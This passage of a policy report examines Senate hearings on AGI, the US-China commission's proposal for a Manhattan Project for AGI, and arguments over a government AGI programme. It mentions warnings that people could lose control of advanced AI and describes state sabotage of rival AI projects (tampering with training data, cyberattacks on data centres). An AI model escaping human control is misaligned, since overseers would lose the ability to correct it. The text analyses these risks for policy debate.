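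The witnesses were also an unusual sample. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and those who resign over safety are probably among its most worried employees. A Senate subcommittee has little reason to invite an engineer who thinks AGI is fifty years away. On the other hand, agreements like OpenAI's may have silenced other critics. Colleagues also influence one another, so forecasts from people at the same company are not independent.

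*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings, found that most participants came from the technology industry. Leach argued that industry representatives repeatedly presented AI development as inevitable, and that senators then treated slowing it down as impossible. The September witnesses were critics of the industry, but Saunders shared some of this outlook. He said that whether AGI took three years or ten, "the stuff is coming down the road". Mitchell, who had worked in the industry for more than ten years, questioned whether anyone should be trying to build AGI.

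### Testing, disclosure and whistleblowers

Saunders wanted the law to require independent testing before and after a system's release, with the results shared. He favoured rules that apply only once tests show that a system has a particular dangerous capability. Toner called these "if-then commitments", and several AI companies had adopted voluntary versions. As with the licensing threshold Altman had proposed, Congress could write such a rule without predicting when AGI will arrive. It would decide in advance what a company must do if, for example, its model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

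The rule's weakness is that it depends on accurate tests. If the science of measuring AI is as immature as Toner said, a model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing, which is a strong reason to fund the research she recommended. Saunders also warned of a company putting billions of dollars into a system and then finding unresolved safety problems just before release. He thought companies would behave better if they knew the requirements from the start.

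Toner wanted developers to report on their training data, safety tests, internal use of new models and real-world incidents, which would make lawmakers less dependent on what companies chose to tell them. Mitchell wanted developers to document their work at four stages, from data preparation to deployment. They would have to write down who might use a system, who else it might affect, and what could go wrong in contexts they had not intended. She hoped this would make them think about harm before they built anything. Both witnesses suggested that companies could show confidential material to approved outsiders rather than publish everything.

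The main argument for new whistleblower protection was that existing law had a gap. It generally protects people who report illegal acts, but Toner explained that few laws restricted AI development, so an employee might see something very dangerous that broke no rule. Blumenthal agreed that a company's failure to build safety features might not be illegal, so whistleblower law might not cover an employee who reported it. Saunders wanted protection for anyone who reported a serious risk to society, and an official contact who understood the subject. Mitchell said that employees had no one to ask when they were unsure, and that companies could easily retaliate and give a different reason for it.

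"Risk" is much vaguer than "crime", and a company could reasonably fear that an employee would cite a risk to excuse leaking trade secrets. The open letter attached to Saunders's testimony addressed this fear by proposing that companies set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Employees would use that process first, and would be free to go public only if it didn't exist yet or had failed. Members of the next Congress proposed whistleblower protections in their own bills.

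The licensing in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was heavier regulation than these proposals. Saunders and Harris endorsed parts of the framework by name. Toner praised the senators' work on it, but the licences she proposed were for auditors.

### What the senators asked

Seven senators (Blumenthal, Hawley, Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar, Padilla and Blackburn) asked questions, according to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account. Some of them came and went because of a vote and other hearings. Thirteen senators had come to hear Altman in May 2023, and five had attended a hearing that July.

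Two of them asked about AGI or human-level AI. Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians, as she had in 2023, but she also asked Toner whether AI that can act is a different danger from AI that can think, and how this related to AGI. Toner said the two were distinct, but that companies were already adding software to chatbots so that they could act by themselves. She said the results were still "pretty basic". She recalled a proposed test in which someone gives an AI about $100,000 and it has to turn that into $1 million.

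Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said one could describe the company that way, but the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Hawley also asked her to explain why competition with China did not justify doing nothing, a point he called "very important and helpful". She replied that China regulated its AI industry quite heavily, was struggling to keep up, and had trouble getting advanced chips because of American export controls.

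Durbin contrasted AI development with the Manhattan Project, which he brought up two months before the US-China commission did. The government had inspired, funded, staffed and built the atomic bomb, while private companies were building AI. He wondered how officials could regulate an industry whose expertise they could not match. Mitchell thought the government could hire good people, but noted that technology companies offered million-dollar packages.

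In 2023 Kennedy had asked about people using AI to "kill all of us". This time he asked whether a chatbot should tell customers it was a robot, and what good a licence would do. He told the witnesses that the public did not understand what they were talking about and that "many times, neither do I". Klobuchar asked about journalism and election deepfakes. Padilla asked about a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models.

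The clearest change since 2023 was in Blumenthal's language. He now used the term AGI in his opening statement, said that AI as smart as people was "very far from science fiction", and described "one to three years" as the latest prediction before the committee. As in July 2023, he had picked the early end of the witnesses' ranges. Leach noticed that senators often dropped the qualifications from witnesses' claims about AI's benefits, such as curing cancer, and Blumenthal did the same with AGI dates. Some press coverage did too. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported the three-year claim and the gaps that remained, but not Saunders's view that it would probably take longer. An article in Time called AGI "an impending reality".

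Near the end, Blumenthal became the first senator at the hearings covered here to ask witnesses directly when AI would be as smart as people. He said he would not ask it "unless you want to answer". Saunders gave his 10 per cent estimate, Mitchell questioned the idea of human-level AI, and Toner did not answer. Harris suggested that the date "might not be that important" because the same policies were needed anyway.

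Blumenthal agreed with Harris, saying that abuses were already happening and that he wouldn't believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years. This is a sound reason to regulate existing AI without waiting for a forecast. The date still matters for anything beyond existing AI, because Congress could let auditors and measurement science develop gradually if it had twenty years but not if it had three. A year after publishing their framework, he and Hawley still had no bill text to show the witnesses, though Blumenthal hoped it would be ready "very, very shortly".

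## November 2024: the US-China commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, two months after Saunders and Toner testified, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. In May, the four senators behind the Senate roadmap had been unsure what AGI was or whether anyone would build it. They had asked committees to find out, but the commission made its recommendation without waiting for their findings.

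### Who the commissioners are

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. It is part of the legislative branch, according to USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), and sends Congress an annual report recommending new laws or government action. The majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of its twelve members. None of the twelve who served in 2024 was a sitting member of Congress.

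Commissioners hold hearings, receive briefings and travel, then vote on a report that their staff help prepare. In 2024 they heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings. All twelve voted to approve the report, according to their covering letter in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important, and the AGI programme is listed first. MeriTalk reasonably called it the top recommendation, though the letter does not say that the ten are ranked by importance.

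The unanimous vote is weaker support for the AGI programme than it sounds. The commissioners voted on a report that also covered tariffs, unsafe consumer goods, the Middle East and Taiwan. A commissioner who cared mainly about trade could have approved it despite doubts about the AGI programme, and the letter gives no separate vote counts for the recommendations.

Some press coverage credited the proposal to the wrong people. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, implies that legislators made the proposal, though the article correctly attributes it to a commission. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, called the commission a "US congressional group", which could also mean a caucus of members. The Washington Times (2024) more accurately called it a "congressionally chartered panel". Congress only received the proposal, although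 its leaders had picked the people who made it. Members hearing a claim about AGI is the weakest of the signs of seriousness set out earlier.

### What Congress would have to do

The commission recommended that Congress set up and fund the programme, let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", and direct the secretary of defence to give AI supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating.

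Congress would have to authorize the programme, perhaps in the annual defence act, and appropriate money for it. The armed services committees, or whichever others claimed jurisdiction, would have to agree to the authorization, and the appropriations committees would have to agree to the funding.

The request about contracts matters because Congress normally provides money for a limited period, and federal law forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. This makes it risky for a company to spend billions of dollars on a data centre over several years, since the government may no longer be a customer when it is finished. A multiyear contract commits the government to several years of purchases and usually promises the company a payment if the government cancels early.

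The Pentagon can already sign such contracts for weapons and other goods, but the law is meant for things like ships and aircraft. Officials must expect the design to be stable, the technical risks not to be excessive and the cost estimates to be realistic. A contract for data centres or computing time might meet these conditions, but one for AGI would not, because nobody has a design for it or knows what it would cost. This is presumably why the commission asked for "broad" authority. Congress would have to relax rules that it wrote to stop the government from committing to buy things that might not work.

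The third request concerns scarce supplies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first, and the Defense Priorities and Allocations System applies this power through two ratings. Suppliers must fill DO-rated orders before unrated ones, and DX-rated orders before both. The Decoder described DX programmes as those with "the highest national priority".

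Suppose a manufacturer can deliver 10,000 AI servers this quarter and a cloud company has ordered all of them. Then an air-defence programme with a DO rating orders 2,000, and the AGI project, with a DX rating, orders 9,000. The AGI project gets its 9,000, the air-defence programme gets the last 1,000, and the cloud company gets nothing until the next quarter. The manufacturer must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority extends to chips, cables and cooling equipment.

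The secretary of defence can already give a programme a DX rating, so in this part Congress would be ordering the secretary to use an existing power. The commission asked for the rating to cover "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could mean almost anything from a processor to a power transformer. DX orders rank equally with one another, so the more things the Pentagon rates DX, the less priority each one gains.

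A DX rating would also do little to relieve the most important shortage, that of advanced chips. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) explains that American companies such as NVIDIA and AMD design the most advanced chips, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. The rating can force NVIDIA to supply one customer before another, but it cannot force a factory in Taiwan to make more chips. The most likely contractors also already had plenty of chips by anyone else's standards. The commission noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building computing infrastructure with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced processors.

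### What the commission left out

The recommendation has no budget, whereas the senators' roadmap had asked the Appropriations Committee for $32 billion a year for AI research. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission had stressed public-private partnerships but given no specific investment strategies.

The recommendation also names no lead agency. It mentions the secretary of defence only in connection with the DX rating. The Pentagon, the Energy Department (which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories) and a new civilian agency would run very different programmes, with different secrecy rules and different ideas of what AGI is for.

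The commission set no deadline and did not forecast when AGI might arrive. The closest it came to a schedule was the phrase "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which means that the programme should go as fast as leadership requires. People do not usually race towards something they expect in fifty years, so the commissioners probably thought AGI was fairly close. But in 2021 an earlier commission had told Congress in a draft that the necessary breakthroughs were "decades away", and this one did not say that the estimate had changed, or why.

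The commission also attached no safety conditions, although every witness who had warned the Judiciary subcommittee about advanced AI had asked for tests, licences, recalls or an off-switch. The recommendation includes nothing on protecting the finished system from theft either, even though Saunders had told senators in September that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. This is a strange omission, because in the same chapter the commissioners complained that Chinese companies were renting restricted American chips through cloud services and building their models on American open-source ones. If China can obtain the finished system, the United States will have funded China's AGI as well as its own.

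Because it was making a recommendation and not drafting a bill, the commission could reasonably leave the project's budget to congressional committees. But it gave much less detail about the project, its most ambitious proposal, than about three others in the same list. It wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess, within 180 days, how well the agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war. It also wanted a new outbound investment office with dedicated staff, and a task force on export controls that would report to the national security advisor, have its own budget and staff, and include officials from five named departments.

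Private companies were building AI, as Durbin had pointed out in September, and the commission proposed to pay them without saying how much control the government would get in return. Companies also built much of the original Manhattan Project under contract, but the Army directed the work and the government owned the bombs. The commission didn't say who would direct the work on AGI, and "acquiring" AGI could mean owning the system, running a copy on government servers or buying a subscription.

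### Where the idea came from

The technology chapter draws on a public hearing of 1 February 2024, consultations with experts and open sources. Commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg co-chaired the hearing, according to *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That testimony covered Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind it, and how China governed the technology. In the chapter, the commissioners also cited witnesses from the RAND Corporation on online propaganda and quantum computing, and an expert on biotechnology, but they cited no one on AGI.

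The hearing explains why the commission wrote about AI, but not why it recommended a race to AGI. The best evidence on that is a later remark by Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled what he had told the other commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". By his account, the proposal was his. There is no public record of how the others responded or whether anyone argued for safety conditions or a smaller programme.

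Helberg was the proposal's other prominent advocate. On the day of its release, he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". Martina and Tong mentioned that he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US government. Palantir might well have hoped for some of the money, since the commission wanted contracts for AI companies "and others". That is a reason to check his claim carefully, but it is not evidence that the claim was false. Eleven other people with other jobs also approved the report.

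Kuiken still appears among the commissioners in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), and Helberg does not.

### Was China racing to AGI?

The technology chapter was the obvious place for any evidence the commissioners had for Helberg's claim. Its section on AI runs to about 26 pages, with some 250 endnotes, and never mentions AGI. The term appears only in the recommendation at the front of the chapter.

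The section does contain plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. By one estimate, the state had put more than $150 billion into the semiconductor industry since 2014, and in May 2024 it announced a further fund of $47.5 billion. It planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. China had also become much better at keeping its best researchers. Its share of the world's top 2 per cent of AI researchers rose from less than 3 per cent in 2019 to 12 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 per cent.

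None of this is specific to AGI. A government that wants to lead the world in AI may be thinking of face recognition, factory robots and better chatbots, and most of what the commission described fits that picture. Its section on the Chinese military is a good example. Researchers at CSET had gone through almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found 119 that appeared to involve AI. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence and surveillance systems and by predictive maintenance and logistics. These are narrow systems for particular jobs. (The contracts also predate ChatGPT, as the commission acknowledged, so they are a poor guide to Chinese thinking in 2024.)

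The commission's evidence also suggests that China was behind. One think tank put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese generative AI trailed American systems by at least a year, and in April the chairman of Alibaba put the gap at two years. The head of Baidu complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Censorship also burdened companies, which had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave "safe" answers, plus a list of 5,000 to 10,000 that the models would refuse. The commission did report that by June 2024 two Chinese models had, by some measures, reached roughly the quality of GPT-4. But GPT-4 was more than a year old by then, and analysts expected newer American models soon.

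A country that is behind can still be racing, and may have more reason to, so the absence of evidence in the chapter doesn't show that Helberg was wrong. The 2017 plan doesn't help either side much, because it predates large language models and Chinese leaders could have changed their minds about AGI without announcing it. The commissioners also received classified briefings and, according to their letter, put some of what they learned into a classified annex where appropriate. Evidence of a secret Chinese AGI programme would belong there. The briefing subjects they listed publicly, such as Taiwan's priorities and Chinese overhead surveillance, don't include AI, but these are only examples.

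Still, Helberg said publicly that "China is racing towards AGI," and the public was entitled to see some support for that claim. It was not easy to defend on the commission's evidence. He could easily have defended a weaker claim, that China might be racing to AGI and that the United States should not take the chance.

### The first-mover argument

The case for the programme does not depend entirely on Helberg's claim. Kuiken told a hearing on the report that "being the first mover on artificial general intelligence is critical", and that if China got there first the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (both quoted in The Washington Times). This argument works even if China has not started, as long as it might start later. It also assumes that AGI is feasible within a period worth planning for and that whoever builds it first will keep the advantage.

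The commission did not argue for either premise. It gave no expert opinion on the feasibility of AGI, the subject of its first recommendation, though it did discuss the prospects of other technologies. In the same chapter, it reported that the Defense Science Board expected quantum sensors to have "operational utility" between 2024 and 2029, and that a RAND physicist thought the highest-impact uses of quantum computing, such as breaking codes, were unlikely before 2030. It also explained humanoid robots' problems with batteries and moving parts, said the realistic timing was unclear, and quoted a bank's forecast of a $38 billion market by 2035. For AGI, it could have cited witnesses before the Judiciary subcommittee, who had been giving forecasts since 2023.

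On lasting advantage, the chapter begins with the general claim that whoever leads in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and benefit "far into the 21st century". The commission needed to show that AGI is such a technology. Its own history of Chinese science policy includes a case that suggests otherwise. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 after a national programme called Project 596, nineteen years after the Manhattan Project succeeded, so the American lead was valuable but not permanent. AGI might be different, for instance if the first system could help its owner build better ones faster than anyone could follow, but the commission did not make that argument.

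### Mistakes and a confused definition

The AI section has several mistakes that a specialist would probably have caught. The commission wrote that "OpenAI's generative model ChatGPT-3" surprised China's AI industry in late 2022, but OpenAI never released anything with that name. ChatGPT is a chatbot that originally ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. The commission also described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model", and wrote that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. It counted 81 overseas clusters of Chinese data centres right after giving three figures for them that add up to 83.

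These mistakes are easy to explain. The commission studies economic and security relations with China, and its staff list has policy analysts for economics and trade and for security and foreign affairs, but nobody with a technical job title. The mistakes are also mostly harmless. Somebody who confuses a chatbot with the model behind it can still be right that a machine able to do all human intellectual work would change the balance of power, and people who know how ChatGPT works have told Congress much the same. To refute the recommendation, a critic has to go beyond correcting product names and show that AGI is infeasible or that racing to build it would be a mistake.

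I would not dismiss the errors entirely, though, because of how the recommendation asks to be believed.

The commissioners gave no argument that AGI was feasible or close, so readers who accept those points are relying on the commissioners' judgement. Their carelessness about the technology is a fair reason to rely on it less. A longer report that made the same mistakes but argued properly for the programme would have deserved more trust.

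The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half describes AGI and the second half something closer to superintelligence, so a system that reasoned, wrote and planned about as well as an ordinary adult would meet one and fail the other. (MeriTalk and The Washington Times both quoted the commission as writing "usurp" instead of "surpass". The commission's published report and chapter have "surpass", so the two outlets may have worked from an earlier version.)

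The ambiguity matters more in a purchasing programme than in a speech or a newspaper article, because a contract needs some way to tell whether the supplier has delivered. A company might give the Pentagon a system that does the work of a competent analyst, lawyer or engineer, but not of a brilliant one, then say it has built AGI and ask for its final payment. The Pentagon's lawyers could point to the second half of the definition and reply that AGI has not yet been achieved. Many billions of dollars would depend on which half counts, and the two halves could be met years apart, so even a perfect forecaster could not have told Congress when the programme would finish.

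Toner had told senators in September that they did not need a perfect definition of AGI. She was right about measures such as transparency rules, but a programme to acquire AGI is one of the few policies that need one.

### The commissioners explain

On 4 February 2025 Axios published an interview with Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who had become the commission's vice chair. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with the quality of its AI models, and Congress and the new Trump administration had little interest in regulating AI.

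Kuiken gave some details that the recommendation had left out. He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which had both relied on contracts with industry. He said the commission had "sort of left" the details to the executive branch. By his account, then, the lack of a lead agency and investment plan was deliberate. But the recommendation was addressed to Congress, which decides how much to spend and on what conditions.

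Axios then asked about the concern that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States government had the capability, and would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. The first part of his reply was about who should own AGI if somebody can control it, but Bengio, Russell and Saunders had warned that perhaps nobody could, in which case the owner's nationality would make little difference. He acknowledged the risk in the second part, but did not say who would confront it or at what stage of the programme.

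Schriver thought the administration wanted to "unleash" American companies but was not "completely allergic" to regulation as the technology developed. He would be more worried if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

Kuiken gave his most revealing answer when asked about DeepSeek. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone thought. This is a more candid reason for the recommendation than Helberg's. It suggests that the commission was acting as a precaution, without proof in the classified annex or anywhere else that China was racing to AGI. Intelligence agencies miss things, and if losing the race would be as bad as Kuiken believed, it makes sense to act before the evidence is complete.

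The same reasoning would support the programme whatever the evidence, because signs of Chinese progress would be a reason to race and a lack of signs would mean only that the surprise had not happened yet. DeepSeek showed that Chinese companies could come closer to the American frontier than many people had expected, which undermines the estimates of a one- or two-year gap in the commission's own chapter. It did not show that the Chinese government had a programme to build AGI, or that one was needed to keep up. Schriver drew a narrower lesson, calling the timing of the news "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tightening export controls, a policy the commission had supported in far more detail than the AGI programme.

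Axios reported that the commissioners would keep circulating their report among legislators and officials. Congress was mostly busy with a budget bill at the time.

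## Arguments for and against a government AGI programme

The US-China commission recommended a race to AGI but gave Congress very little argument for one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, like Saunders a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, had published a much fuller case five months earlier in a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by 2030.

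He imagined AI and cloud companies joining the government in something like a joint venture, which would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He did not expect soldiers to take over the laboratories. He thought Congress would fund the venture and that it would cost trillions of dollars.

### The case for a national project

The commission had claimed that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, and Aschenbrenner described how that might happen. He argued that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, its owner could set a hundred million copies to work on the next version, and they might make ten years' progress in one year. A lead of a few months could then decide a war. He thought superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.

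An American lead over China would be worth little if China could steal the trained model. A model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the system. Aschenbrenner doubted that a private company could keep the weights from a determined intelligence service. The government could vet and monitor researchers, move them to a secure site and physically defend the data centres. He thought this added security was almost reason enough for a national project.

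Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claimed that the party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, since successful spying leaves no public trace. Saunders's sworn account of how he could have stolen GPT-4 is better evidence of weak security, but it doesn't show that anyone had exploited it. Government control wouldn't guarantee security either, since Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, penetrated the Manhattan Project.

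A national project could also pool the chips that rival companies use separately, which might improve safety as well as speed. If three companies are level, none can stop for three months to investigate a worrying test result without falling behind the other two. A single project well ahead of China could, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, "spend some of our lead" on safety.

His remaining argument was that a chief executive should no more command superintelligence than the nuclear arsenal. He said that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Toner, dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

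Aschenbrenner's case for a government programme depends on several assumptions about timelines. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essay, lists some of them: spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency will each grow about a hundredfold, and this will be enough for AI that can automate all cognitive work. His case also requires the step from AGI to superintelligence to take only a year or two. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay based its claim that AGI was imminent on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If progress stalls short of AGI, Congress will have spent trillions of dollars without getting the technology the programme was meant to build.

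The reply found the premises believable but denied that a government takeover follows from them. Aschenbrenner had described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the government will step in whether or not it should. Legislators deciding how to vote need to know whether it should. Aschenbrenner thought so, and called the project the only sane option, but a reader could accept his prediction and still oppose the project.

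### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The original Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its peak year it took 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and 1 per cent of federal spending. The first estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. The B-29 bomber programme cost more, at about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

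The Manhattan Project directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. Turnover was high, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) estimated that about 485,000 people in all worked on the bombs during the war. The core team Aschenbrenner envisions would have only a few hundred researchers. Most of the money would buy chips, buildings and electricity, and the government would have to compete for them with companies that already want them, whereas in 1942 no private companies were competing with it to build atomic bombs.

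The wartime project was also secret, even from most of Congress. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave officials what the Research Service called essentially a "blank check". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this secrecy as a hidden advantage, because managers could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. The commission was therefore asking Congress to imitate a programme that had succeeded partly because it avoided congressional scrutiny. An AGI programme could hardly do the same, because it would need far more money and would take over a well-known industry. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate should confirm its key officials.

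The Manhattan Project's scientists had one product to make, a bomb, and would know it worked if it exploded. They were not sure which method would succeed, so they built plants for two fuels, uranium and plutonium. The government was the only customer. AGI, by contrast, has no agreed test, and its customers would include banks, hospitals and any other employer of knowledge workers.

During the Manhattan Project, the government also tried to own the knowledge behind the bomb. According to Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents*, the project's patent division recorded more than 5,600 inventions from 1942 to January 1947 and prepared about 2,100 secret patent applications, covering everything from raw ore to the finished bomb. In AI, companies own the leading models, and many of the methods are published or known to researchers who can change jobs. A national programme would have to buy, license or seize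 this knowledge before it could keep it secret.

### How large a training run could the government afford?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to quantify such a programme without recommending or predicting one. They imagined the government spending $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. NASA received the same share of GDP at the peak of the Apollo programme, and the Manhattan Project received half that share.

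| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual spending | $244 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 |
| Yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar | 1.3 times |
| Computing speed per dollar at the start | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Share of the chips' full speed achieved | 0.4 |
| Gain from using less precise arithmetic | 2 times |

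Hardware gets cheaper each year, so three years of spending are worth 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion, or about $779 billion at first-year prices. That would buy chips capable of 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. Over 100 days, at 40 per cent of full speed and with the speed-up from less precise arithmetic, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected NVIDIA's sales and estimated that American companies would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They calculated that pooling these would allow about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. This looks high, because an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 27 million of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ under the table's assumptions. Both results are close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train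 GPT-4, and Berg and Ho thought it would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend. A programme with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would perform about half as many operations as the table implies, or 6 × 10²⁸.

The weakest assumption concerns electricity. Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They thought this was feasible because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. But they multiplied the power requirement by 0.4, the figure they had used for computing speed, as if a chip working at 40 per cent of its full speed used only 40 per cent of its full power. Chips still use a lot of electricity while waiting for data or for one another. Without the 0.4 multiplier, the requirement would be 18.5 gigawatts, more than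 twice the planned gas capacity. The true figure is probably between 7.4 and 18.5 gigawatts, so power could be a much more serious obstacle than they suggested.

Berg and Ho also acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that the government would push up prices by buying so many, and that engineers need time to run smaller experiments before a very large one.

Private spending has since made the government's hypothetical budget look less extraordinary. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, while the whole three-year government programme would cost $732 billion. Not all of the companies' money is for AI, and the AI share is divided among many data centres, products and customers, so none of them could put $725 billion into a single training run. Still, a lack of private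 money is no longer a good reason for the government to step in.

### Companies are already fast

If companies can spend this much, a government programme might only slow them down. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, warned that a central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might lose the innovation that comes from competition. Security requirements could slow it further. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are Chinese citizens, and a project designed to keep secrets from China would have to decide whether to admit them.

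The best reply is that dividing chips among competitors is wasteful. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating them would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. Aschenbrenner also wanted the government involved mainly to guard the weights and take responsibility for the decisions, not because it is fast. But the government can provide much of the security without merging the companies. Forethought suggested that it could set strict security standards for several companies or protect them itself.

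### AGI is too vague to buy

The Research Service compared the Manhattan and Apollo programmes with federal research on energy, which began in earnest after the oil crisis of 1973. Energy research cost more in total, $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, but people have generally considered it less successful. The Service thought the earlier programmes benefited from having a single clear goal and the government as their customer. The energy programme had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell in a private market. The government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support projects that industry considered too uncertain, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell.

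AGI looks more like energy than like the atomic bomb, because its most valuable uses would probably be commercial and even the commission's definition of AGI was confused.

Congress could get around this by paying for things it can define. It might fund a data centre that meets a published security standard, then a model that passes a particular test, and continue only if each stage works. The Manhattan Project's managers also had to decide what to build before they knew which method would succeed. Staged funding would suit a cautious programme, but it gives up most of what makes a Manhattan Project different from ordinary procurement, and a contractor could pass every test without building AGI.

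### Rivals and sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a national race to superintelligence would provoke other countries to stop it. China would have a reason to intervene, they argued, because it would be at the mercy of the United States if the American project succeeded, and in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the 2021 commission on AI.

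China could begin by spying, then bribe insiders to tamper with the training data, attack the data centre's cooling system through the internet, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it would deter any country from trying to get far ahead in AI. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

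Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that officials afraid of losing a race to a rival might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

"Superintelligence Strategy" described the commission's proposal as a compound in the desert with the stated aim of a "strategic monopoly", but the commission had mentioned neither. The description fits Aschenbrenner better, since he ended his chapter on a government project with "See you in the desert, friends". Contracts with several companies for work in existing data centres would be less provocative than a desert compound, though the commission's talk of a race would add to the provocation.

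China might not attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, opposed a race but doubted that it would lead straight to a preventive war. They argued that politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it, that cyberattacks might not be enough, and that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they thought this restraint might disappear if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

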